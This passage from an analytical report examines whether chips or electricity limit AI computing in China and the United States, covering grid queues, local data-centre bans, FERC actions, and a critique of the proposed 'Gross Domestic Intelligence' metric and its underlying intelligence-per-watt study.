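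The claim that China has cheap power is fair for its western data centre hubs but doubtful for the country as a whole. For AI, the relevant price is the one data centres pay. Data centres in western China with direct supply and a local subsidy very probably pay less than most American ones, while those in the east that buy from the grid may have no price advantage.

Electricity is a small part of the cost of AI computing, so the dispute matters less than it seems to. Xie calls electricity the dominant cost, and Xinhua cites industry estimates that it makes up 60% to 70% of data centres' operating costs. But operating costs normally exclude chips, which are by far the largest expense in an AI data centre. In the comparison above, each extra cent per kilowatt-hour would raise the yearly cost of the Ascends by only 1.3%.

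### How many data centres Chinese chips can fill

Chinese companies delivered 1.65 million AI chips in 2025, 41% of the 4 million sold in the country, according to Tom's Hardware's *China adds homegrown AI chips to 'secure and reliable' procurement list*. Huawei shipped about half of the 1.65 million. If every chip drew about 1.4 kilowatts, as in Huawei's CloudMatrix systems, the Chinese companies' chips would need 2.4 GW and all 4 million about 6 GW. China's new power plants could supply about 60 GW more than the growth in demand required that year, so chips were in much shorter supply than electricity.

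This arithmetic casts doubt on some announcements. In July, *China's Z.ai reportedly powers up 1GW data center* (Hsiao, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that Z.ai had completed a 1 GW site running only on Chinese chips. Using the full 1 GW would take roughly 700,000 Ascend chips, more than 40% of what Chinese chipmakers delivered in 2025. The 1 GW figure probably refers to the capacity of the site's power connection, and the chips inside may draw far less.

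The official projection for 2030 also assumes many more chips. The extra 630 terawatt-hours equal a constant load of 72 GW. If ordinary servers used half of that, it would take about 25 million AI chips with the power draw of Huawei's to use the rest, or 5 million a year. That is slightly more than China bought from all suppliers in 2025 and three times what its own companies delivered. Fewer chips would be needed if each drew more power.

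Morgan Stanley expects Chinese suppliers to meet about 76% of the country's demand for AI chips by 2030, and JPMorgan forecasts 80% by 2028. If Beijing keeps foreign chips out, the Chinese share rises even if Chinese factories make no more chips, because the total supply shrinks. Tom's Hardware notes that all the makers on the government's approved list compete for production at SMIC, whose factories ran at more than 93% of capacity in 2025. The orders to buy Chinese chips guarantee those makers customers, which may help them invest, but the orders add to the shortage in the meantime.

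### Whether electricity will decide the contest

Many people in both countries think China's electricity supply will give it an advantage in AI. OpenAI warned that the United States could not keep its AI lead if an "electron gap" with China persisted. Yew and Wen report that Elon Musk, whose company xAI builds some of the largest American data centres, predicted that China's larger and faster-growing electricity supply would eventually help it outstrip all other countries in computing power. Li compares the contest to a barrel that holds only as much water as its shortest stave allows, and says that America's shortest stave is power. OpenAI and Musk want quicker approval for power plants and data centres, and the *Global Times* speaks for the Chinese government, but these motives don't make the argument wrong.

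China's compute is limited mainly by its supply of chips. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to sell the equivalent of 23 million H100s in 2026 and Huawei to make the equivalent of 880,000. If American buyers take 78% of Nvidia's output, which was their share of all new compute early in the year, they get about 18 million. Huawei's production would match the American chips in use only if 95% of those 18 million had no power. Doubling Huawei's figure to allow for other Chinese makers lowers the threshold to 90%. American grid delays are serious, but nobody has suggested that they idle close to that share of chips.

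The behaviour of Chinese companies supports the same conclusion, since they rent Nvidia chips in other countries while their own has electricity to spare.

Electricity could become decisive later. Trivium China's *China subsidizes power for AI data centers* (2025) predicts that China will build data centres far faster once it solves its chip supply problems, but leaves open whether it will do so before the United States fixes its grid. Epoch AI's forecasts for Huawei suggest that China won't solve those problems by 2028. If Chinese factories did catch up in the 2030s, China could install chips as fast as it made them, provided it had sites, power lines and power stations ready.

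## America's shortage of grid power and the federal response

American companies can buy the best AI chips but often struggle to get electricity to the data centres that would hold them. The United States has plenty of gas and coal, and for most of the year its power plants could produce much more than they do. But it lacks spare capacity on the power lines between those plants and the sites where developers want to build. Works in Progress' *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* gives xAI's Memphis data centre as an early example. When it opened in 2024, it could reportedly draw only 8 megawatts from the grid, so xAI installed 422 megawatts of gas turbines on the site and ran it partly on those for months while waiting for a better connection.

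### Why power does not reach the site

Electricity travels from a power plant along high-voltage lines to a substation, where transformers lower the voltage for local customers. On the way, it spreads over every available path, so buying power from one plant does not reserve a route to the buyer's building (McEntush 2026, *Why Texas Is Making Data Centers Wait*). A new 500-megawatt customer can overload a line many miles away.

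Grid operators simulate the network at its busiest hours before they let a large customer or a power plant connect. If the simulation shows an overload, the operator estimates the cost of new lines or transformers, and the developer decides whether to proceed. The utility starts building only after the developer decides to go ahead. The median power plant waited less than 20 months for a connection in 2005 and 55 months by 2023, according to Works in Progress.

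Many of the projects in the queue will never be built. Operators have traditionally charged little to apply and handled requests in order of arrival, so developers apply early, sometimes for the same project at several sites. Developers have withdrawn 72% of the requests made since 2000. A withdrawal can force the operator to redo its studies of other projects, because those studies assumed upgrades that nobody will now build.

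The queue of large customers in Texas grew from 63 GW at the end of 2024 to 474 GW in June 2026, and about 90% of that was data centres. Data centres worldwide have a capacity of about 120 GW, according to the IEA figures in Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (2026). Most of the Texas requests must be duplicates or speculation. Even McEntush, whose employer, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, invests in AI companies, accepts that planners cannot tell which requests are real.

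Equipment is another cause of delay. A company can build a data centre in two or three years, but a high-voltage line or substation takes about twice as long. Power transformers used to arrive within 6 to 12 months of an order and now take 24 to 48, according to *I data center per l'IA sono pronti ma restano al buio*, an article in the Italian magazine Panorama.

In some regions, power plants are becoming scarce. PJM, the country's largest grid operator, runs the network from Chicago to New Jersey. It forecast that peak demand would grow by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, with data centres accounting for 30 GW, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* (2026). In 2025 PJM could not buy enough future generating capacity to cover its projected demand, partly because many gigawatts of wind and solar projects had waited five years or more for a connection.

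### Forecasts and who makes them

In its *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026, the IEA projected that the world's data centres will use 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, twice as much as now. AI facilities account for about three-quarters of the increase, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). The agency found that demand from planned data centres in Texas and Northern Virginia far exceeds the peak demand those grids can support, and it does not expect developers to build them all. It also expects shortages of memory chips, chip packaging and power equipment to slow construction for several years.

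Forecasts for the United States often come from organisations with a stake in the subject. Rystad Energy's *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America's Data Center Pipeline* (2026) and S&P Global Energy's *2026 US Data Centers and Energy Report* come from companies that sell market research. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, quotes a range the Energy Department collected from major projections. Ostrovsky's *What you need to know about AI energy use* (2026), written for Epoch AI, extends the recent growth rate to the end of the decade.

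| Source | What it measures | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| IEA | World data centre capacity added by 2030 | 120 GW |
| Rystad Energy | US capacity added 2027–2030 | 121 GW of 300 GW announced |
| Energy Department's range | US data centre demand added by 2030 | 35 to 108 GW |
| Ostrovsky | Total demand from US AI data centres by 2030 | up to 100 GW |
| S&P Global Energy | US data centre electricity, 2025 and 2030 | 366 and 728 terawatt-hours |

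Some of these estimates measure capacity and others measure use. The IEA's 1,000 terawatt-hours equal an average draw of 114 GW, less than half of the 240 GW of capacity it expects by then. At the same ratio, Rystad's 121 GW of capacity would draw about 58 GW on average, well inside the Energy Department's range. But Rystad still expects the United States alone to add as much capacity in four years as the IEA expects from the whole world, so at least one forecast is probably wrong. S&P's starting figure also looks high, probably because it counts more facilities. It is at least 58% above Americans for Responsible Innovation's estimates for 2024, a much larger gap than the 17% by which the IEA found that data centres' use grew worldwide in 2025.

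Warnings of a shortfall also need care. Howden, an insurance broker that arranges cover against such risks, calculated that data centre demand is growing by 19% a year and the grid by 2% (Arshad, *A 'mismatch in timing'*, 2026). The comparison exaggerates the national problem, because data centres used only 4.4% of American electricity in 2023 (eWeek, *AI Data Center Power Demand Is Testing the Grid*, 2026). Growth of 19% on that base adds about 0.8% a year to national consumption. However, most of the increase falls on a few regions.

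Goldman Sachs estimates that developers may complete only half of planned capacity in the near term, according to The Week's *Data centers*, a press digest. Mills (2026) reported in *Power is probably the forever bottleneck* that the bank had warned the grid was becoming AI's biggest constraint. Goldman raises money for power and data centre projects, which a shortage makes more valuable.

### The votes of 3 November 2026

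A developer also needs local permission to build. On 3 November, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centres, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people, where voters rejected an extra review for some industrial projects. The election site Ballotpedia counted 47 measures decided in 2026, of which 46 favoured tighter limits (Chen, *Election results 2026*, 2026). Ohio towns and cities approved 21 of the restrictions, according to Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026). The measures ranged from permanent bans to limits on size. One in Kansas imposes a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day.

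*Midterm rout for data centers* (Mother Jones, 2026) describes opponents' complaints about higher electricity bills, water use and air pollution. The evidence on bills is mixed. The IEA found no clear link so far between data centre growth and electricity prices, and a large customer can lower other customers' bills by sharing the fixed costs of a grid with spare capacity. But wholesale prices in PJM's region rose 76% in the year to early 2026, and an independent monitor attributed up to a quarter of the rise to data centres. The evidence on pollution is firmer in Memphis, where Ostrovsky reports that nitrogen dioxide levels spiked near xAI's site after the company installed its turbines.

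Local data center bans have likely delayed only three US projects so far, totalling 2.3 GW, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* (2026). The figure comes from SemiAnalysis, which checked more than 300 bans against construction records. SemiAnalysis expects 38 GW to come online in 2027. Most bans freeze new applications for a limited time and do not affect projects that already have approval. Michigan has 45 bans but almost no planned projects in the places they cover. SemiAnalysis finished its audit before the November votes and left out a pause on permits across Texas.

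Texas lifted that pause on 17 November, but its governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, has promised another from January. The state's grid operator, ERCOT, has also stopped approving large connections until it completes an audit in December. Rystad Energy estimates that a new pause lasting until September would delay about 3 GW. Slow construction delays much more, over 20 GW, or nearly a third of the 72 GW that Rystad expects in 2027 and 2028.

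The backlash may have a more lasting effect on the price of reserving power. Virginia will require 14-year commitments and up to $1.5 million of collateral per megawatt for contracts signed from January, so a 500-megawatt site could have to put up $750 million. Speculators will find that hard to afford, and if fewer of them apply, the queue would be shorter for developers who intend to build.

### What Washington has done

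The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for faster permits, fewer closures of existing power plants and quicker connection of reliable new ones. An executive order signed the same day told agencies to shorten environmental reviews for data centres with more than 100 megawatts of new demand and to make federal land available. The Energy Department chose four of its own sites, in Idaho, Kentucky, South Carolina and Tennessee, for data centres and power plants. It has also used emergency orders to keep old plants open past their retirement dates.

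These measures address only part of the delay. Most data centres stand on private land, where a town or county decides on zoning and the state regulates the sale of power to the customer. A shorter federal review can speed up a pipeline or a project on federal land, but it does not add local substations. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reports that the administration has also tried to calm voters by getting technology companies, utilities and governors to sign a "ratepayer protection pledge" that data centres will pay their own way.

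In October 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates transmission between states, to take charge of connecting large customers. FERC's response on 18 June 2026 stopped short of what the administration wanted, according to *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (Sorg and Paullin, 2026). FERC ordered six regional grid operators to either justify their rules for large customers or propose better ones, and left retail service and siting to the states. *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision* (Howland, 2026) reports that Commissioner David LaCerte said FERC would dictate solutions if the operators failed. The orders do not cover ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, because its grid lies mostly outside federal jurisdiction.

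The grid operator PJM wanted to be able to cut off large new customers that did not bring matching generation. In October FERC rejected most of that plan because it intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). It let PJM keep a registry of large customers. As a result, PJM cannot single out data centres for disconnection before homes or hospitals in an emergency, although it expects a shortage from 2027, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*.

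Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026), a law firm's summary, compares the six operators' proposals, all filed by the end of November. PJM wants to study new customers and new power plants together in a single 12-month process. The Southwest Power Pool, which covers the central plains, would spread at most $25 million of upgrade costs per connection across its region and charge the customer the rest, so a customer whose connection needed $100 million of upgrades would pay $75 million. New England's grid operator would require any customer that wants guaranteed service to bring new supply.

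These measures will not connect a data centre soon. FERC has yet to rule on the proposals, and PJM expects to accept the first applications under its new process in late November 2027. The economic consultants Jeff Makholm and Laura Olive expect the whole approach to fail, according to Mondaq's *"Large Loads"—Meaning Data Centers—Won't Wait* (2026). They argue that grid operators are not neutral and that rules written for public utilities do not suit an industry as new and risky as AI.

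### Generating power on site

Many data-centre developers no longer wait for a grid connection. By one estimate, operators of 62% of data centres are considering generating their own power. Microsoft signed contracts for more than 5 GW of such generation in 2026, and Google is installing 930 MW of gas turbines at an off-grid campus in Texas, according to SemiAnalysis (2026). Engineers call these plants "behind the meter" because their power doesn't pass through the utility's meter.

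On-site power is quick, but it usually costs more than grid power and is less reliable. It can also require turbine blades, which are in short supply, and new gas pipelines. After New Mexico regulators blocked a pipeline meant for an Oracle project, the company warned that it might delay or cancel the work. Developers who build beside an existing power plant face a different objection, because they take electricity that other customers were using. Texas regulators let CyrusOne, a data centre company, build a 760-megawatt campus next to a gas plant on condition that it could cut its use or switch to backup power within 30 minutes.

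### The Duke proposal for flexible data centres

That condition resembles a proposal with a much larger aim. Grid companies build for the few busiest hours of the year, such as very hot afternoons, which leaves much of their equipment idle the rest of the time. *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025), by Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University, estimates how much constant new demand the existing system could serve if the new customers reduced their use whenever total demand would otherwise pass its previous peak. It covers 22 regional systems that together carry about 95% of national peak demand.

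| Share of the new customers' yearly electricity use given up | New demand the system could serve |
|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW |
| 0.5% | 98 GW |
| 1% | 126 GW |

A cut of 0.25% equals 22 hours a year at full power, but in practice it would mean partial reductions over about 85 hours, typically for an hour or two at a time. At the prices used to compare Nvidia's and Huawei's chips, a Blackwell chip loses about $10,000 of its value in a year. Leaving it unused for 0.25% of the year therefore wastes about $25, compared with the full $10,000 if it waits a year for a grid connection.

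But 76 GW is an upper limit for generation. The study compared supply and demand across whole regions and did not model the local lines and substations that cause many of the delays. Factories, heat pumps and electric cars will also use some of this capacity. Existing plants would have to run more hours, and many of them burn gas or coal.

Data centres would also have to be willing and able to cut their power use. Training runs use thousands of chips in sync, so slowing some holds up the rest, and customers want answers on hot afternoons as much as at any other time. Batteries or backup generators could cover brief reductions in grid power. Ostrovsky observes that data centres would already be cutting back if it were easy.

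Grid operators have started to add this idea to their rules. PJM proposes to connect customers sooner if they can reduce their use within five minutes of an order. A customer that fails once would lose the service for 120 days, and a second failure would end it. The Southwest Power Pool's version for places that need no new lines would cut customers off whenever the local price passed $25 per megawatt-hour (2.5 cents per kilowatt-hour). That threshold is low enough that it could stop a data centre for far more than 22 hours a year.

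### The argument that power will not stop the build-out

Epoch AI's researchers think people worry too much about the power shortage. Ostrovsky writes that American supply will "probably" keep up, because power costs little compared with chips and anyone willing to pay for the chips can probably pay for the power. xAI brought a 140-megawatt data centre online in 122 days by using gas turbines.

The chip prices above support this. If on-site generation doubled the price of power from 8 to 16 cents a kilowatt-hour, the yearly cost of a Blackwell chip and its electricity would rise by $1,520, or 13%. Leaving the chip idle would waste $10,000 a year, or 53 cents for each of the 19,000 kilowatt-hours it would have used. A company with idle chips should pay several times the normal price for electricity if that is the only way to run them.

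Construction forecasts also fit the argument. SemiAnalysis says its forecast has barely moved in a year despite the bans and queues. It expects 38 GW to be due in 2027, more than double the 2026 figure, which implies somewhat less than 19 GW this year. If American buyers take 78% of the 5.9 million chips that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to sell in 2026, those chips will need about 10 GW. That leaves room for other companies' chips and ordinary servers. Both forecasts could be wrong, and some chips will surely wait for buildings, but the figures do not suggest that a large share of American chips lacks power.

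The argument is weaker for the years after 2028. Buyers can pay to move up the queue for turbines and transformers, but factories cannot quickly make more of them. Rystad expects American capacity additions to fall from 72 GW in 2027 and 2028 to 49 GW in the following two years, although later projects are always harder to predict. Rhodium Group found that bottlenecks would prevent much new generation from opening by 2030 even if data centres demanded more, so existing gas and coal plants would run more. In that case the build-out could continue, but with more pollution and probably higher prices for other customers.

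### What efficiency changes when power is the limit

When a data centre already uses its whole grid connection and has more demand than it can serve, more efficient chips increase its output but don't reduce its electricity use. Suppose a 100-megawatt site does 100 units of work and its customers want 150. If new chips do 40% more work per watt, the site produces 140 units and still draws 100 megawatts. It would need less power only if efficiency rose by more than 50% and lower prices did not bring in more customers.

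Epoch AI estimates that the energy efficiency of leading AI chips has improved by 40% a year. Across the 38 GW due in 2027, one year's improvement adds as much computing capacity as another 15 GW of data centres filled with the older chips. Those 15 GW are more than six times the capacity that SemiAnalysis found the local bans had delayed.

A data centre's computing output depends on more than its chips' rated efficiency. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts GPUs at about 40% of an AI data centre's power, with the rest going to cooling, networks, other processors and losses. If engineers cut this other power use per GPU by a sixth, a 100-megawatt site could run about 11% more GPUs. CSIS's *The Rise of "Watt's Law"* adds that a chip waiting for data still uses power, so steady output matters more than peak speed. Software that keeps chips busy can therefore partly substitute for a larger grid connection.

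Efficiency gains have not reduced demand for power so far. The power needed to train a leading model has doubled every year even as chips improved. To keep it level, chips would have had to become 2.8 times as efficient each year instead of 1.4 times. Kim, Prasad and Wagner (2026), in *Powering Data*, estimate that better chips, cooling and model designs could cut energy use 10- to 40-fold, but think this is unlikely to offset growth fully. The economist Todd Buchholz is more hopeful, arguing in an article quoted by The Week that data centres will shrink as computers always have. But when computers went from house-sized to pocket-sized, people bought billions of them, and the same rebound effect could multiply data centres.

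Scarce power also shortens the working life of chips. If energy efficiency improves 40% a year, a new chip does about 2.7 times as much work per watt as one designed three years earlier. An American operator already using all the power its grid connection can supply therefore has good reason to switch off old chips that still work and use their power for new ones. A Chinese operator with spare electricity and too few chips would keep both running.

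## The American proposal to measure Gross Domestic Intelligence

In November 2025 Dunnmon, Narayan and colleagues, in *Maximizing American Gross Domestic Intelligence with Hybrid Inference*, proposed a national statistic for AI modelled on gross domestic product. They wanted the United States to judge its position by how much useful AI work it can do, not by how many data centres it builds. To raise that amount quickly, they suggested that laptops and phones answer easy requests while data centres concentrate on hard ones. Their formula for Gross Domestic Intelligence (GDI) is:

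GDI = IPW × min(PA, PC)

Intelligence per watt (IPW) is the useful work that models and chips do for each watt they draw. PA is the power the country can deliver to its AI chips, and PC is the power those chips would draw if they all ran at full capacity. A slow, cool-running chip can do more work per watt than a fast one, so Dunnmon and colleagues say IPW should be compared between systems that answer equally quickly.

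The proposal classifies China as compute-bound and the United States as energy-bound. Carnegie Endowment (2026) likewise calls the American lead in AI data centres fragile because of grid capacity and permits. The evidence that China is short of chips is strong. It is less certain that the United States is energy-bound, since construction forecasts suggest that most American chips get power.

The Duke University proposal for flexible data centres did not satisfy Dunnmon and colleagues, because it would still send nearly all requests through large sites that need permits and grid connections. They propose a router, a program that decides for each request whether a small model on the user's own device can answer it well enough. If not, the request goes to a data centre. Homes and offices already have power connections, so this adds chips and usable power at the same time. In effect, the plan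 adds a second product to the formula:

GDI = (IPW × min(PA, PC) in data centres) + (IPW × min(PA, PC) on personal devices)

### The study behind the proposal

Three of the four proposers also worked on *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025), the study that supplies most of their evidence. The researchers gave about a million questions to more than 20 small models from Alibaba, OpenAI, Google and IBM, each using at most 20 billion parameters per token. They ran the models on Apple's M4 Max, a chip for high-end personal computers, and on workstation and data-centre chips from Nvidia, AMD and SambaNova. For comparison, they tested three leading models of the time, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

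Half a million of the questions were prompts that people had typed into ChatGPT. Another half million were reasoning problems in subjects such as mathematics and physics, and about 38,500 came from two multiple-choice exams. Every test consisted of one question and one answer. The researchers removed chat prompts that were not in English and questions longer than 32,000 characters.

Software marked the exams against an answer key. For the reasoning problems, a language model acted as judge and compared each answer with a reference. Chat prompts have no single right answer, so the judge compared the small model's reply with one from Qwen3-235B, a much larger Alibaba model, and a tie counted as a success. One appendix identifies the judge as GPT-4o and another as Qwen3-235B. If the second appendix is correct, Qwen3-235B was grading other models against its own replies.

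Intelligence per watt is a model's average accuracy divided by the average power the chip draws while answering. The researchers read the power from the chips' own sensors, which can be wrong by 10% to 15%. The table gives their results for each year's best small model and personal chip. The power row is calculated from the other two.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Mixtral 8x7B | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-OSS-120B |
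| Chip | Nvidia Quadro RTX 6000 | Nvidia RTX 6000 Ada | Apple M4 Max |
| Questions answered successfully | 23.2% | 48.7% | 71.3% |
| Average power | 293 watts | 271 watts | 171 watts |
| Accuracy per kilowatt | 0.79 | 1.80 | 4.18 |

The score rose 5.3-fold in two years. Better models raised accuracy 3.1-fold, and better chips cut power by a factor of 1.7.

Dunnmon and colleagues rely on a higher figure than 71.3%, saying that small models correctly answered 88.7% of the questions. This counts a question as answered if any of the 20-odd models got it right. Some of those successes are luck. One of the exams offers ten options per question, and if 20 models guessed at random, at least one would be right on about 88% of the questions (1 − 0.9²⁰). Real models know a lot and tend to make the same mistakes, so luck adds far less than that. But a user who doesn't know the answer still can't tell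 which model is right.

An appendix to the study puts the share of reasoning problems that at least one small model could solve at 63.0%, against 88.3% in the main results. For chat, the appendix figure is 98.4%. The two appendix figures average 80.7%, the share Saad-Falcon and colleagues used when they simulated a router, so 80.7% is a safer estimate than 88.7%.

### Where the claimed gains come from

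Dunnmon and colleagues say that using personal computers would add 30% to 40% to America's inference capacity. They assume 14 million data-centre accelerators, each capable of about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, and 70 million personal computers with AI chips, averaging 150 trillion each. About 40 million of the computers are Macs, and most of the rest have Nvidia graphics cards. On these assumptions, the computers' combined capacity is 37.5% of the data centres'.

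That share is shrinking. By Epoch AI's count, the United States had the equivalent of about 11 million H100s at the start of 2026, and Nvidia's sales could add another 18 million during the year. The capacity of the same 70 million computers would then equal 18% of data-centre capacity, down from 49%.

The second claim is that GDI, defined here as the number of questions the country can answer, would rise two to four times. In the calculation, data centres run Qwen3-235B, which uses 22 billion parameters per token, and laptops run GPT-OSS-20B, which uses 3.6 billion. An answer from the large model therefore takes 6.1 times as much compute. If data centres have enough capacity to answer all of today's questions with the large model, laptops with 37.5% of that capacity can answer 0.375 × 6.1 = 2.3 times as many with the small one. The gain then depends on how many of the suitable questions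 the router sends to laptops.

| Suitable questions sent to laptops | Share of all questions | Most that data centres allow | Most that laptops allow | Resulting gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 53% | 2.1 times | 4.3 times | 2.1 times |
| 80% | 71% | 3.4 times | 3.2 times | 3.2 times |
| 100% | 89% | 8.8 times | 2.6 times | 2.6 times |

A perfect router gives a smaller gain than one that finds 80% of suitable questions, because it sends laptops more work than they can handle. Even if laptops had 40% of data-centre capacity, the gain could not exceed 3.4 times, which is below the claimed four. The calculation also combines the success rate of the best of more than 20 models with the compute needs of GPT-OSS-20B, which succeeded on only 66.7% of questions on average. At that rate, a router that finds 80% of suitable questions yields a gain of 2.1 times.

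Most of the gain comes from the smaller model, which a data centre could run too. If the router sent 71% of questions to GPT-OSS-20B inside the data centre, the average question would need 0.29 + 0.71 ÷ 6.1 = 0.41 times as much compute. The same data centres could then answer about 2.5 times as many questions without any laptops, and adding laptops would raise that number by at most 37.5%. American companies have already made part of this gain, since many of their customers send routine work to cheap models.

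The calculation also assumes that every laptop can work at full speed all day. A small model on an M4 Max takes about 3.5 seconds per question, so a person who asks 50 questions a day would keep the chip busy for about three minutes. To use the remaining capacity, laptops would have to process other people's questions, and those people would lose the privacy that is one of the main attractions of using their own devices.

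### Whether laptops would save electricity

Saad-Falcon and colleagues simulated 80.2 million requests over a day, with four small models on M4 Max chips and Qwen3-235B on an Nvidia H200 that served 16 requests at once. A router that was right 80% of the time cut energy use by 64.3%, compute by 61.8% and cost by 59.0%, compared with sending everything to the large model. They attribute the savings mainly to the smaller models and acknowledge that the laptop chips are less efficient.

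The 64% figure seems to leave out nearly all of the laptops' electricity. The router moved 64.6% of requests from the data centre to laptops and saved 64.3% of the energy. With a perfect router, the figures were 80.7% and 80.4%. For the savings to be that close to the share of requests moved, a laptop would have to use less than half a percent of the energy the data centre uses per request.

The study's measurements make that very unlikely. An M4 Max used about 840 joules (watt-seconds) per question with a heavily compressed Qwen3-4B and roughly 15,000 with Qwen3-8B. An Nvidia B200 handling 64 requests at once used 548 joules per question with Qwen3-8B. The 64% is therefore better understood as electricity saved in data centres. The country as a whole would save less, and might use more.

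Data-centre chips have two efficiency advantages over laptop chips running the same model. With one request at a time, the B200 delivers 1.4 times as much accuracy per watt as the M4 Max. Its advantage per joule is larger, at 1.6 to 2.3 times, because it also finishes sooner. Data centres can also process many requests together, which a laptop with one user can seldom do. Processing 64 requests together instead of one improved the B200's accuracy per joule by a factor of 11 to 20. Together, these advantages make the B200 about 30 times as efficient as the M4 Max.

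That comparison counts only the chips' own power. Epoch AI estimates that GPUs use about 40% of an AI data centre's electricity, and including all the rest would still leave the B200 more than ten times as efficient. This weakens the claim that moving easy questions to laptops raises the nation's intelligence per watt. The plan could still help where a data centre cannot get a bigger grid connection, because a laptop plugs into an ordinary socket.

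### Problems with the unit of measurement

Power is the wrong measure of a country's output because it leaves out how long a job takes. Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested MiniMax-M2.5 on 80 command-line tasks, running it on both an M4 Max and a server with eight Nvidia H100s.

| | Apple M4 Max | Eight Nvidia H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 37.5% | 39.7% |
| Average power | 295 watts | 1,151 watts |
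| Time | 22.3 seconds | 2.0 seconds |
| Energy | 6,580 joules | 2,300 joules |
| Accuracy per kilowatt | 1.27 | 0.35 |
| Accuracy per million joules | 57 | 173 |

The M4 Max scores 3.7 times as high as the server per watt, but the server scores three times as high per joule. A gigawatt of M4 Max computers would complete about 57,000 tasks a second and a gigawatt of the servers about 173,000, yet the GDI formula with these per-watt scores would put the Apple machines ahead. Dunnmon and colleagues recommend comparing systems that take the same time, which would remove the contradiction, but the published scores are not based on such comparisons. Hazy Research's free measuring software, *Intelligence Per Watt*, reports both scores, and the per-joule score would suit a national statistic better.

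Accuracy is also a poor unit of intelligence. On an iPhone, IBM's Granite 4.0 Tiny scored slightly higher per joule than Qwen3-4B, although it answered 28.5% of questions correctly, compared with Qwen's 38.0%. A user who needs correct answers gains nothing from wrong ones that use less energy. The measure also gives a recipe and a difficult engineering calculation equal weight.

*Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) proposes a similar ratio but defines intelligence as the ability to adapt with limited resources. In *Where is AI in GDP statistics?*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) measure the AI sector in dollars, estimating its output at about $250 billion in 2025 and its growth at roughly 2,600% a year after adjusting for quality. Their growth rate depends heavily on that adjustment, just as GDI depends on the choice of test.

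Analysts at the bank Morgan Stanley use the phrase "Gross Domestic Intelligence" differently from the Stanford group. Their version concerns access to GPUs, network equipment and data centres, according to the South Korean news site Digital Today. A chip without power would presumably count in the bank's version but add nothing in the Stanford group's formula. In a 2026 note to investors, the analysts suggested that their measure "may well become an important investment overlay" for comparing countries, as Moneywise's *GDI could become the hottest new metric for measuring economies* reported. *AI Competitiveness Framework*, from the US Congress's audit agency, GAO, groups its indicators under four headings: science and technology, human capital, governance and the economy.

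### Long jobs for agents

Single-turn questions poorly represent current data-centre work. The study's limit of 32,000 characters is roughly 8,000 tokens, while the average request in DeepSeek's live traffic on Huawei chips had about 98,000. If single-turn questions used a fifth of American data-centre compute, moving 71% of them to laptops would free only about 14% of the total, too little to triple the country's output.

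The multi-turn test with MiniMax-M2.5 compared the same model on different hardware, so it does not show whether a small model can replace a leading one. *OpenJarvis* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan et al., 2026) tested this directly by replacing Claude Opus 4.6 with Qwen3.5-9B in two popular agent programs and leaving everything else unchanged. Accuracy fell by 25 to 39 percentage points. On GAIA, a test of research tasks that require tools, one program's accuracy fell from 58.0% to 19.2%.

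Much of that loss came from the programs' instructions and tool descriptions, which their developers had written for the larger model. After the researchers adapted these to Qwen3.5-9B, the gap narrowed to between 5.6 and 16.5 points, and the GAIA score recovered to 41.5%. The best model they ran locally, Qwen3.5-122B, averaged 80.3% over eight tests, compared with 83.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Even at 4 bits each, its 122 billion parameters take up about 61 gigabytes, more memory than most laptops have. Local models can therefore do some agent work well, but ordinary laptops will struggle with the hardest jobs.

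### China has devices too

Dunnmon and colleagues call America's stock of personal AI chips an advantage that China cannot easily copy, but they give no count of China's devices. According to their inputs, about 60% of the world's Macs and three-quarters of its computers with Nvidia's RTX graphics cards are outside the United States, and some of those must be in China. They also note that Huawei trails Apple and AMD in chips for consumer devices.

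China could gain proportionally more from the plan than the United States, even with far fewer machines, because it has much less data-centre compute. Based on Epoch AI's shares, the United States had about 10.8 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2026 and China about 1.5 million, a ratio of about 7 to 1. At 150 trillion operations a second each, America's 70 million computers add the equivalent of 5.25 million H100s. If China had a third as many such computers, they would add 1.75 million, more than doubling its total, and the ratio would fall to about 5 to 1. The one-third figure is hypothetical, but counting personal devices in both countries reduces America's proportional lead unless China has very few of them.

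The software would not hold China back either. Alibaba made three of the four small models and the large model in the routing simulation, as well as the strongest local model in the agent tests.

### What the proposers want Washington to do

Dunnmon and colleagues advise the US government to keep its export controls on advanced accelerators and the machines that make them, because the controls stop China from turning cheap electricity into computing. They recommend tax breaks for companies that move inference to customers' devices, and privacy and federal purchasing rules that favour local processing. They also want incentives for American laboratories to publish small open models, and intelligence-per-watt standards for customers who ask utilities for a connection.

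The standards would need careful design. A standard based on the published scores per watt could reward slow machines that use more electricity per answer, while one based on energy per correct answer would favour well-run data centres over laptops. The tax breaks could similarly reward companies for moving work to less efficient hardware in places where the grid has no shortage.

Privacy and resilience are better arguments for local processing than saving electricity. A question answered on the user's own laptop never reaches a company's servers, and the laptop keeps working when a data centre or an internet connection fails.

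## The sale of Nvidia's H20 and H200 chips to China

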